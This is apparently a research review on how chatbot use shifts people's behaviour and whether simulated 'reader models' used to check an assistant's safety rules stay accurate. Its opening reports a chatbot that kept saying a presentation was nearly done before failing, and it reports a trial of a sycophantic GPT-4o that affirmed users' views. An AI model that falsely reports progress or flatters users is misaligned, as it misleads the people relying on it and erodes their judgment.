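People may keep using AI even when they trust it less. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One business owner had asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It replied several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in other parts of her life. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said that their trust couldn't be broken because they had never trusted the chatbot in the first place.

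The sample is small, and Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who used AI every day, so it excluded anyone who had stopped using it because of such errors. But the cases still show that people's reliance on AI can differ from their trust in it. A safety rule about readers' behavior therefore needs a model of that behavior. In the stroke example, a reader might say in a survey that chatbots are unreliable and then stay at home anyway.

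The largest experiment here on how people come to rely on AI lasted three weeks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, recruited 1,400 American adults who matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and analyzed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups talked with different versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, or a challenging one that questioned their reasoning. The fourth group had no AI. People in the AI groups were asked to hold 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship.

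Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. This effect appeared early and persisted for the rest of the trial rather than growing steadily, so a developer who tripled the first week's change to predict the result would probably have overestimated it.

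Of the ratings participants gave after each conversation, only feeling understood by the AI rose over the three weeks, and it rose with both the sycophantic and the neutral version. Mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. In the four-week British trial of warm and cold chatbots, people came to feel less understood by their AI. The trials used different models and topics, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results, but a developer could not assume that ratings of one assistant would drift even in the same direction as ratings of another.

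By the end, the sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although it spent no less time with other people. All these effects are small, and the main one is based on people's stated inclination rather than a record of whom they asked. Nearly 16% of those in the AI groups did not complete all 12 conversations. Use of "delve" rose for about a year and a half before it began to fall, so a three-week trial can't rule out a later reversal.

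### Norms at a university and in science

People also change their minds about when AI text is acceptable. Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (*From Novelty to Normalisation*, 2026) surveyed students and staff at Ulster University in Northern Ireland every February from 2024 to 2026. They report 1,665 participants, though their yearly counts add up to 2,023, perhaps because some people answered more than once. Students' experience with tools such as ChatGPT grew over the two years. Their belief that AI has value in education showed no clear change in the first year, then fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the second, a drop that a forecast made in 2025 would have missed.

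Some norms hardly changed. Few people in any group trusted AI to mark assignments in any of the three years. Gerard and colleagues report in their results section that students' support for restricting AI use in coursework grew, but in their discussion they report that it shrank. They drew a new sample each year, all from one university, so the changes may partly reflect differences in who answered.

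*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change from an even smaller survey. Among volunteers at a German institute, daily AI use rose from 52.4% (11 of 21) in the first round to 95.7% (22 of 23) in the third, about six months later. The two rounds did not include all the same people. The paper describes the survey as a pilot, and its results are not a sound basis for estimating the rate of change elsewhere.

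At the other extreme, *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use in scientific writing* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026; not the Chen team that analyzed Arena) followed 71,133 scientists who had published as first author every year from 2023 to 2026. The team scored each abstract by how closely its wording resembled text from GPT-3.5 and classed those above a certain score as AI-assisted. An author counts as "resistant" if fewer of their abstracts are classed as AI-assisted than a statistical model predicts from their field, career stage and other characteristics. In 2023 and 2024 taken together, 52.9% of the authors counted as resistant. By 2025 the share was down to 44.1%, and a year later it was 37.2%.

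The researchers applied the label "resistant" based on wording, without asking anyone's opinion. A "resistant" author may object to AI, have no access to it or be happy with their old methods. The measure may also become less valid as models and writers change. Newer models no longer write like GPT-3.5, so it now misses some AI-assisted abstracts, and it may flag scientists who don't use AI but have picked up ChatGPT's vocabulary.

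The smooth overall decline would be a poor guide to how any one author changes. Some people moved into the resistant group while more moved out. Among those who were resistant at first, the strength of their early resistance explained only 2.4% of the variation in their scores in 2025 and 1.4% in 2026. More than half of the initially resistant authors in mathematics and in physics and astronomy were still resistant in both later years, compared with about a quarter or less in computer science, engineering and business. If the share of resistant authors kept falling by seven or eight points a year, it would reach zero in about five years, which seems unlikely given how many in some fields stayed resistant.

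### How change reaches people who do not use AI

Initially resistant authors with at least one non-resistant collaborator had scores about 0.06 lower in 2025 and 0.05 lower in 2026 than those without one, which amounts to five or six more AI-assisted abstracts in every hundred. They may have learned to use AI from the collaborator. The collaborator may also have edited the joint abstract, in which case the author's own habits need not have changed. Or people with similar habits may have chosen to work together. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

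Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, describe how such changes might spread more widely. They call gradual changes in beliefs, confidence and standards of evidence "cognitive drift", and the resulting changes in behavior, such as checking AI answers less often, "behavioral drift". For example, one member of a family might repeat a chatbot's political claims with great certainty and never check them. The others, hearing these claims at dinner, might come to accept a lower standard of evidence even if they have never used the chatbot. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose this as a framework for research and have no data on how often it happens.

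Yakura and colleagues used a simulation to show how far a word could spread in this way. They started with a voter model, in which each simulated person repeatedly copies the word choice of a random neighbor, then added some random switching and one source that never changes its word. When that source was connected to many people, as a popular chatbot is, its word spread much further than when the source had only an ordinary speaker's connections, and it reached people with no direct link to the source. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't measure how much the mechanism contributed to the rise of "delve".

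If drift spreads between people, a reader's own history with chatbots is an incomplete measure of exposure. Someone who has never asked an AI about a headache may have heard from a sister that chatbots tell everyone to see a doctor, and skip that line the first time they see it. People who don't use AI would therefore be a poor baseline, because comparing users with them would miss any change the two groups share. The podcast study has a similar weakness. If ChatGPT also made some of the donor words more common, the 44% is only how much more "delve" rose than the donor words did.

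## Are individuals changing, or is the audience changing?

The share of readers who respond dangerously to a message can rise because individual readers change, or because different people start using the assistant. The average looks the same in both cases, but if readers themselves have changed, the developer has to collect new responses and retrain the reader model on them. If only the audience has changed, the old responses are still accurate, and the developer can reweight them to match the new mix of people.

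### Two ways to get from 4% to 8%

Suppose 2% of people new to chatbots stay at home after reading the revised stroke message, compared with 10% of experienced users, who tend to skip the line about seeing a doctor. In January, three quarters of the assistant's readers are new, so the overall share is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%, which satisfies the 5% rule. During the year, many experienced users switch from a rival product, and by December they make up three quarters of the audience. The share is now 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8%, so the assistant breaks the rule even though no reader responds differently than in January.

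To correct for this, the developer can give each old response a weight, which *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls an importance weight. For a reader of type x,

w(x) = (share of type x in the new audience) / (share of type x in the old data).

A new user's response from January now counts 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 as much as before, and an experienced user's counts three times as much. With these weights, the January data give the correct 8% without a new survey.

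Now suppose the audience stays the same, but the rate rises from 2% to 6% among new users and from 10% to 14% among experienced ones. The average is again 8%. This time every weight equals 1, so reweighting leaves January's 4% unchanged.

In practice, both things may happen at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates them for a model's prediction errors, and the same method works for response rates. It compares old and new responses on one shared mix of people, S, made up only of types that occur in both audiences:

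change in responses = Σ S(x) · [new rate(x) − old rate(x)].

The rest of the change in the average comes from changes in the makeup of the audience. If the audience shifts to half new and half experienced users, and both groups' rates rise by two points, the average again rises four points to 8%. Two of those points come from changed responses and two from the changed audience.

Refitting the model every time can be less accurate than reweighting it. *Online Label Shift* (2023) compared the two methods on synthetic data and images when only the proportions of the classes had changed. Retraining the classifier's last layer was often less accurate than reweighting and at best about as accurate, although it needed more computation and more labeled data.

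### Six months of Bing Copilot

Researchers need to sample the whole audience repeatedly and also follow individuals to find out which kind of change is happening. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did both with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from April to September 2024. They also collected every conversation 11,905 users had in those six months, choosing roughly equal numbers of users who were active on one day, two days, and so on up to 50 or more. GPT-4o-mini sorted the conversations by task and topic.

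The audience as a whole changed considerably. Between the first ten days and the last ten, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, and requests to open a website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. More complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The combined share of look-ups and website requests fell by 16.8 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two mixes of tasks was at least 0.168.

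Individuals changed much less than the audience as a whole. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Sentence length, their measure of message complexity, rose by 6% to 10%. Task completion rose by at most 2%, though this measure is weak, since two human annotators agreed on only 62% of its labels. The same changes across the whole audience were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Conversations became longer on average across the audience, but those of people active on 11 to 25 days became shorter.

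Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the difference to new users. Among people who had used Copilot on only one to four days, those who started later already behaved more like the later audience. Heavy users also differed from light ones from the beginning, so most of that gap did not come from practice.

The sampling may explain part of the trend, however. To follow people from roughly their first conversation, the researchers excluded anyone who had used Copilot between January and March, so nearly all the remaining users in early April were new. By September, the sample also included people who had joined in spring and kept coming back, mostly heavier users. Someone who joined in late September also had little time to be active on more than four days, so the last group of apparently light users probably includes some who would later become heavy users. The audience could therefore have come to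 look more like heavy users even if each month's newcomers were alike. That would still be a change in composition, but it should level off as the audience matures, while a real change in who joins could continue.

A single snapshot would have shown only that experienced and new users differ. Anthropic (2026) took such a snapshot of Claude users and found that conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, by Claude's own assessment, if the person had signed up at least six months earlier. For similar tasks, the gap was about three points. People may learn to use Claude better, but Anthropic notes that early adopters may have been different from the start and that people who got poor results may have left. The Copilot data make it less likely that learning explains most of such a gap, at least on that product.

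### Heavy users in the training data

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Researchers widely use WildChat to study users and train models, so it is an obvious source of data for simulators of people. But its users most resemble the heaviest Copilot users. Even among light users, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations, compared with 5.1% of Copilot conversations. Creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively.

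A reader model trained on WildChat could therefore be wrong about an ordinary audience even before any drift. Giving WildChat's light users more weight would not be enough, because they are unusual too. Much of the collection also isn't conversation. In the full version, which runs to July 2025, 39% of entries share a long opening template with at least 99 others, which suggests that software sent them.

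WildChat supports the finding that individuals have stable habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. People kept bringing new tasks, but within about five sessions they had settled on two to four ways of wording a request. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

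These habits became less stable when people changed models. Among 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first prompts to the new model differed from the last prompts to the old one about as much as a beginner's prompts differ from one another. These people chose to switch, so they may already have been inclined to experiment. Still, a developer who sees stable habits for six months has little reason to assume they will last after a new model is released.

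### Programmers before and after ChatGPT

A longer study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), found a similar contrast between established users and newcomers. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for indirect signs of AI use in how people practiced. Someone who submits AI-written code should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure.

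Among 1,712 people active both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, practice did not move toward this AI-like pattern after the release, and any movement was away from it. The same test for GitHub Copilot's release in 2021 was inconclusive. But users who entered their first rated contest after Copilot's release shifted clearly toward the pattern. Yao concludes that the change came mainly from newcomers to the site, who brought different habits.

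However, the study's main comparison, which measures each person against their own earlier practice, shows that at least some newcomers changed after they arrived. After ChatGPT's release, first-attempt success rose by 5.9 percentage points more among the newest group than among people who had started by 2018. Before the release, the newest group had done slightly worse on this measure, at 41.4% against 42.9%.

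AI may not have caused that change. People who started between 2019 and mid-2021, before either tool existed, had almost the same first-attempt success as the newest group at the same stage. The gap between the newest and oldest groups was also widest on hard problems, where AI was least likely to help. Beginners may simply have been getting better at programming. Whatever the cause, the stability of established users did not extend to recent starters, and a growing audience includes many of them.

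### What stable habits leave open

These studies measured how people use AI or practice programming, but a safety rule concerns what people believe and do after reading an answer. The studies therefore don't establish that people hardly change or that reweighting will usually be enough. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat logs reveal little about what people believe or do after reading an answer. For example, someone could keep asking health questions in the same words for a year while growing steadily more willing to stay at home on a chatbot's advice.

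Trials that surveyed the same people repeatedly did find such changes. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their reported willingness to act on its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, and their feeling of closeness to it by 0.19. Both rose whether or not the chatbot was personalized. After the five days, people also found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI. The analysis includes only people who completed all five sessions, so the rise can't be due to new people joining. The topic changed daily and there was no group without a chatbot, so some of the rise may have come from the topics or from answering the same questions again. But people rated the chatbot's replies about equally appropriate throughout, so they were not just giving higher scores to everything.

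In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's enjoyment of a warm chatbot fell while their attachment grew. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion as they used an unfamiliar chatbot for a month. From the third week, their responses to the new chatbot resembled their responses to their own companion. That study was not randomized, but it suggests that how someone responds to an assistant in the first week can be a poor predictor of how they will respond in the fourth.

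Stable averages can also hide individual changes that cancel out. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that different Copilot users may have changed in opposite directions, as the San Diego students did in their trust of GitHub Copilot. If half of an assistant's readers become more cautious and half more credulous, a rule about the average could still hold while the danger to the credulous half grows. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a statistical test for this kind of problem. The test looks for subgroups where a model's performance has changed substantially, then checks whether a shift in people's characteristics or in their outcomes explains the change.

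Six months may be too short to show lasting change. Sociologists have had a similar disagreement about attitudes and values. According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), short-term studies concluded that lasting change is rare after the formative years, while longer-running surveys have found changes after major life transitions. Nobody yet has decades of data on people who use AI assistants.

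### Newcomers who resemble nobody in the old data

Even when only the audience has changed, reweighting works only if the old data include people like the new ones. Suppose that by December, a fifth of readers have talked to an AI companion every day for years, and that the January data contain nobody like them. The formula for their weight then divides by zero. If 4% of the other four fifths still stay at home, they contribute 3.2 points to the overall share. The companion users could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so we can conclude from the old data only that the total lies between 3.2% and 23.2%.

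Having a few similar people in the old data would not help much. If companion users made up one in a thousand readers in January and a fifth in December, each of their January responses would get a weight of 200. A January survey of 2,000 people would include about two of them, and the estimate for a fifth of the December audience would depend on those two people's responses.

The developer also has to record the characteristics that affect how readers respond. If Chatbot Arena's later newcomers were harsher because they had used more AI elsewhere, weighting by age and country would not correct for this. Earlier and later arrivals would look the same in the data but respond differently, and the developer would mistake a change in the audience for a change in individuals.

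If the developer records exposure, reweighting can even correct for some changes within individuals. Someone who was new to chatbots in January and is experienced by December has moved from one group to another in the data. If they now respond as experienced users did in January, the January responses still predict theirs. This can't work for the most experienced users, because by December they have had more exposure to AI than anyone in the January data.

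## Do current simulators of people keep up with change?

Reweighting works for readers who resemble someone in the old data. For everyone else, a reader model fitted in January has to extrapolate, and researchers have to compare its predictions with what people do later to see how well it does. Simulators have some error even on the first day. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated customers on how closely they resembled real ones. The best scored 76.0 out of 100, while real people compared with each other scored 92.7. A simulator fails to keep up with change if its error grows beyond this initial level.

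### Early answers and later choices

The most direct test concerns moral judgments. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each description listed eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to five sessions that were on average about two days apart. The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

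The researchers trained a small neural network on one person's answers from one session, then tested it on the same person's later sessions. They looked most closely at 153 people who changed their answer to a repeated pair more often than the median, and for whom the rule that best described their choices also changed more than the median from session to session. For these people, the error of networks trained on the first, third or fourth session rose with the number of questions since training. For networks trained on the second session, the rise could have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

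The error rose only modestly over time. If the study's regression uses natural logarithms, it implies that networks trained on the first session had an error rate for inconsistent people of about 27% on the tenth question after training and 31% on the 240th. For the 147 people who were consistent in both ways, the error rose from about 15% to 17%, and with a second type of network it did not rise. The rise of about four points for inconsistent people, over a little more than a week, was much smaller than the initial gap of about twelve points between the two groups.

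Part of the rise also comes from how the comparison was set up. Keswani and colleagues chose the inconsistent group using answers from all the sessions, including those they tested the networks on. People chosen because their decision rules changed will tend to be harder to predict from old answers.

### How the kidney study separates change from noise

A person who answers the same question differently on Monday and Thursday may have changed their mind or may have had no firm view on either day. To measure how stable answers were, the researchers repeated six of the pairs twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. But the stability score pools all the repetitions, so a reversal within 20 minutes counts the same as one a week later.

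Keswani and colleagues argue that these reversals are more than random noise because they were more common when the choice was hard, when the person weighed many features, and when the person took longer to answer. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone with fixed preferences and slightly random answers would also reverse themselves most often on hard choices, where a little randomness is enough to change a decision between two nearly equal patients.

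A better clue comes from comparing sessions. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session and measured how often two of these models agreed on random new pairs, using the score

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6. The score fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. Constant noise would have lowered the score equally for neighboring and distant sessions, so the way at least some people answered was changing.

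Consistent participants came to rely more on the one feature that mattered most to them, but their values need not have changed. They could have worked out their priorities, or they could have been getting tired of the task. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from an individual's choices alone and would also have to ask people for their reasons.

The kidney study also measured only errors in predictions about individuals. Individual changes can cancel out in an average, so the study can't show whether a prediction for the whole group, such as the share who respond dangerously, would have become less accurate.

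### Does it help to tell the simulator the date?

The developer of a simulator based on a large language model can write today's date or a summary of recent events into the prompt, which isn't possible with a small network. The language model may have enough information about the period to adjust its answers.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested digital twins on a survey that questioned the same Americans repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. A digital twin is a language model prompted with one person's characteristics and earlier answers and asked to respond as that person. The researchers also varied whether the prompt included the date, the state of the pandemic, or news events, some of them invented. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, accuracy on one wave of the survey stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever they added. Accuracy changed just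 as little with two other models. With a fourth, gpt-oss-120b, it changed more but only got worse, falling to between 0.736 and 0.749 when the prompt gave a past date or an invented event. Across all the waves, correct dates and context brought no consistent improvement.

The models usually picked up on the date, and some answers even mentioned the Black Lives Matter protests or the presidential election, but their predictions didn't improve. A person's earlier answers may already have contained most of what the date could add. If people's views had hardly changed, ignoring the date would also not have made the predictions less accurate. But this experiment gives developers no evidence that adding the line "it is now December" will update a reader model built in January.

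In one study, language models also failed to track change across a whole population, where personal histories can't explain the failure. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, used an annual survey of staff in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's network for attacks. For each year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020, they asked seven models to predict what percentage of respondents had chosen each option, and repeated every request ten times. The predictions fitted the real results poorly in every year and did not follow the changes from one year to the next. Random variation was not the problem, because the models gave nearly the same percentages each time a request was repeated.

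The study also compared how well the models fit surveys from before and after their training data ended, which for GPT-3.5 was in 2021. The fit was about equally poor in both periods. If the passage of time were the main cause of error, the models should have fit the earlier surveys well. They had never described security staff well, so they could not have become outdated about them. Most of the models are now old, and two were very small, so newer ones may do better.

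### When the prompt contains recent data

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models and got a more encouraging result. Thirteen language models predicted a household's next answer in 32 tasks from six surveys of American households, covering spending, income, work, housing and expectations about the economy. The researchers set aside all data released after February 16, 2026, later than most of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and found no systematic drop in performance on it.

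This doesn't mean the models had foreseen anything, because each prompt gave them the household's recent history and the last four quarters of growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. They only had to reason from those facts. A reader model could work the same way if the developer had comparable facts about readers, such as how they responded to similar messages last month, but an old reader model lacks those data. The period after the cutoffs was also only a few months long.

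Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models on past survey answers, which is closer to how a developer would build a reader model. When 16 of its predictions were averaged, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat the best commercial models on the kinds of numeric tasks it had trained on. But the researchers assigned calendar quarters to training or testing at random, so a test quarter could fall between training quarters. That makes prediction easier than for a quarter that comes after all the training data.

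The benchmark's simplest baseline assumes nothing will change and repeats each household's last answer. On numeric questions such as spending, the best language model, Claude Fable 5.1, had 12.2% lower error than this baseline. No model beat the baseline on questions about how likely people think various outcomes are. In 26.9% of the main cases of this type, people gave exactly the same set of probabilities as before, and the models predicted too much change. For jobs, the models predicted too little change. In one task, only half of the unemployed people were still unemployed a month later, but the three leading models predicted that 94% to 100% of them would be.

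A simulator that predicts change can be less accurate than one that assumes none. Before trusting a reader model's forecast of how responses will shift, a developer should check that it is more accurate than assuming responses will stay the same as last month's.

### Decades, years and regions

*Simulating Organized Group Behavior* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to how soon an old model needs new data. It uses records of 8,052 decisions by companies, universities, sports clubs and other organizations, along with the situations that led to them. The records for 35 groups came from Wikipedia and went back decades, in some cases over a century. The records for nine technology companies came from news reports between January 2025 and March 2026.

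To look for drift, the researchers split the later part of each group's record into three periods and checked whether decisions in similar situations resembled each other more within a period than across periods. This was true of over 57% of the groups with long records and none of the nine technology companies. Zou and colleagues infer that drift takes a long time to appear. The test can miss small changes, though, and organizations have routines and rules that a person reading a chatbot's answer does not. Chatbot Arena's voters, for example, became much harsher within months.

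The same study compared three ways of handling the drift. Its predictor used a tree of written rules about how a group tends to act in particular situations, such as under pressure from a competitor. A language model made each prediction from the rules that applied. One version kept its old rules. Another rebuilt the whole tree with the newer decisions included. The third checked each old rule against the evidence, dropped those that events mostly contradicted, narrowed those that held only sometimes, and added rules for decisions that no other rule explained. A second language model scored each prediction 100 if it matched the real decision, 50 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the decision. The unchanged tree averaged 68.6, the rebuilt one 67.0 and the adapted one 72.1.

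Recent data helped, then, but only when the old rules that still worked survived. Zou and colleagues' explanation is that adaptation gives recent decisions more weight than a complete rebuild does. The gains were larger for groups that had drifted more, which supports this. It was not a universal improvement, because for technology firms with long records the unchanged tree scored 75.8 and the adapted one 68.8. (How often a deployed reader model needs refitting is a separate question.)

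A small amount of human data can also correct a simulator for places that have none. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an online retailer's experiment in which new features on the delivery options reduced the share of same-day orders. The researchers had a language model choose delivery options as thousands of invented customers, then used human data from 10% of the regions to learn how much weight to give each customer. In the other regions, the weighted customers implied a fall of 0.65 percentage points, close to the real fall of 0.60. But the researchers report that extrapolating to other times was harder than to other regions, so a reader model that works in a new country may not work next year.

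Errors with other causes can also be wrongly blamed on the passage of time. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which simulated respondents, based on a survey's 2025 wave, answered 22 questions added in 2026. Human answers to questions asked in both years were stable, so drift did not explain the simulator's remaining errors on the new ones. That reasoning is sound for attitudes in general, but one new question was about fear of deportation, which could have changed within the year without affecting answers to the repeated questions.

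### Opinion changes that come from the simulator

A developer might try to save money by estimating drift from a simulated panel, asking the same simulated people the same questions twice. Their answers may change a lot because of the simulator alone.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated panels with Americans who answered the same 14 political questions twice, ten days apart. The real people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint on 8.1% of items. When Alibaba's Qwen3.8 played the respondents, the rate ranged from 14.9% to 18.1% across seven common simulation methods.

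Nothing had happened to the simulated people between the two rounds. For each question, the language model assigns a probability to every answer, and the simulator draws one at random. If a simulated person has a 91% chance of being in favor and a 9% chance of being against, two independent draws will differ 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 16% of the time. In a large panel, the switches in each direction cancel out, so the averages stay about the same. The false change appears in a count of how many individuals changed their minds.

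Researchers often make this problem worse by making answers more random, a common remedy for simulated people's tendency to follow their party's line too closely. Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting traits, such as how closely they follow politics and where they disagree with their party. They then sharpened the answer probabilities by raising them to a power of about 6.7 and rescaling, which turns a 60–40 split into roughly 94–6. On Qwen, this lowered the switching rate to 7.4%.

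With Google's Gemma 4, by contrast, all but one of the methods produced fewer switches than real people made, and the new method, with the same settings, produced almost none (0.4%). The 7.4% on Qwen matches the overall rate among real people, but the switches come from random draws, so they don't help predict which people will change their minds or what will change them.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

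Bang and colleagues also tested how simulated people react to a message, which is the main thing a reader model has to predict. After real readers read short news-style texts about federal spending, their views on the topic moved by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Simulated readers run on Qwen with only a demographic profile moved by 0.64. The new method reduced this to between 0.39 and 0.48, which is still four to five times the real shift, even though its simulated population gave stable and fairly realistic answers.

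Li and Ji (2026) tested this mismatch on a much larger scale in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing people's climate beliefs, actions and support for climate policies. For every simulation, they measured the average distance between a simulated response and the real participant's response. They also measured the error in the treatment effect (the difference a message makes compared with no message).

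A simulator that predicts responses more accurately can predict effects less accurately, because an effect is the difference between two average responses. If a simulator puts the average response 10 points too high both with and without a message, its estimate of the message's effect is exactly right. If it is 10 points too high only with the message, its responses are more accurate on average, but its estimate of the effect is off by 10 points.

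The three language models' errors about individual responses were almost unrelated to their errors about treatment effects, with a correlation across countries of 0.10. Their errors about individual responses were 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly larger than those of two simple regressions, but their errors about treatment effects were 2.1 times as large as the regressions'. Li and Ji found similarly inconsistent relationships between the two kinds of error in two further experiments with 20,785 participants.

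Choosing a simulator by its realism could make its predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji selected prompts using only data from people who had received no message, as a developer without experimental results would have to do. Showing the model examples of similar people's answers gave the most realistic responses, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on climate action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that led the model through a psychological theory of environmental behavior made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine cases, though its responses were not consistently more realistic.

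Actions were the hardest outcome to predict. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking climate action was only 0.11 among real participants, but it was 0.39 in one model's simulated responses, and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. The models seem to have predicted what people would do partly from what those people believed. A reader model with the same fault would predict that someone who agrees a symptom is serious will go to hospital.

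These three language models are old and small, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about today's best models. But the arithmetic applies to any model, and to tests over time. Suppose a developer finds in December that ordinary responses still match the January predictions. The effect of adding "see a doctor today" to a message could have halved since January, and the comparison wouldn't show it unless people had been randomly assigned to see the message with or without that line.

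### Is AI exposure the cause?

None of these tests isolates AI exposure as the cause of a simulator's error. The kidney study didn't vary how much AI its participants used, and the pandemic survey took place before ChatGPT existed. The security surveys span ChatGPT's release, but the simulations were about as inaccurate before it as after. HouseholdBench includes recent data, but its questions are about household finances and expectations, and prices, interest rates and politics also changed over the same years.

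Isolating the effect of exposure to AI would take a randomized trial. Researchers would fit a simulator to everyone's responses at the start, randomly assign people to use an AI assistant or go without one for several months, then show both groups the same new texts. Suppose the simulator's error rises from 5 to 9 points among those who used the assistant and from 5 to 7 among those who didn't. Using the assistant would then account for two of the four points added in the first group, and other changes would account for the rest. The design is feasible, since the three-week trial of sycophantic AI by Ibrahim and colleagues included a randomly assigned group without an AI. That trial measured changes in people, though, not in a simulator's error. Even this design would underestimate the total effect of AI if some of that effect spreads to people who don't use an assistant.

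## What happens when the assistant changes the readers it was checked against?

When a developer uses a reader model to decide what an assistant may send, the model can help cause its own errors. In the stroke example, the verifier approves the reply because the model predicts that 3% of readers will stay at home. It also approves thousands of other replies that end with the same advice to see a doctor. That repetition could be why readers start to skip the line and the share who stay at home rises to 7%. After the developer refits the reader model on these new responses, the verifier approves a different set of messages, and readers begin to adapt to those.

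Statisticians call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Some performative predictions are self-fulfilling. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Others are self-defeating, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted light traffic there. The 3% prediction in the stroke example is also self-defeating.

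The problem is much older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy, and the Lucas critique later raised a related problem for models of economic policy. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the answer to Morgenstern that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Suppose the prediction and the outcome are both shares between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the published prediction. If we plot the outcome against the prediction, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the prediction comes true. The argument proves that a correct prediction exists, but it gives no method for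 finding it, and the correct prediction may describe a situation nobody wants.

### A distribution that depends on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. For a reader model with parameters θ, the distribution map D gives the distribution D(θ) of texts and responses the developer would observe after deploying that model. Here, deploying a reader model means letting the verifier use it to approve messages. Readers never see θ or the model's predictions, so they can react only to the approved messages. The map therefore also depends on the assistant and the safety rule. If the developer tightened the 5% rule to 2%, the same reader model would lead to different messages, and readers would adapt differently.

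The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data can react to a change in the model. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the Wasserstein (or earth mover's) distance, the smallest average distance you have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a single yes-or-no response coded as 1 or 0, it equals the change in the probability of a yes, as does the total variation distance. If ε is zero, readers respond the same way whichever model the developer deploys, and the problem reduces to ordinary prediction.

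The performative risk is the average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

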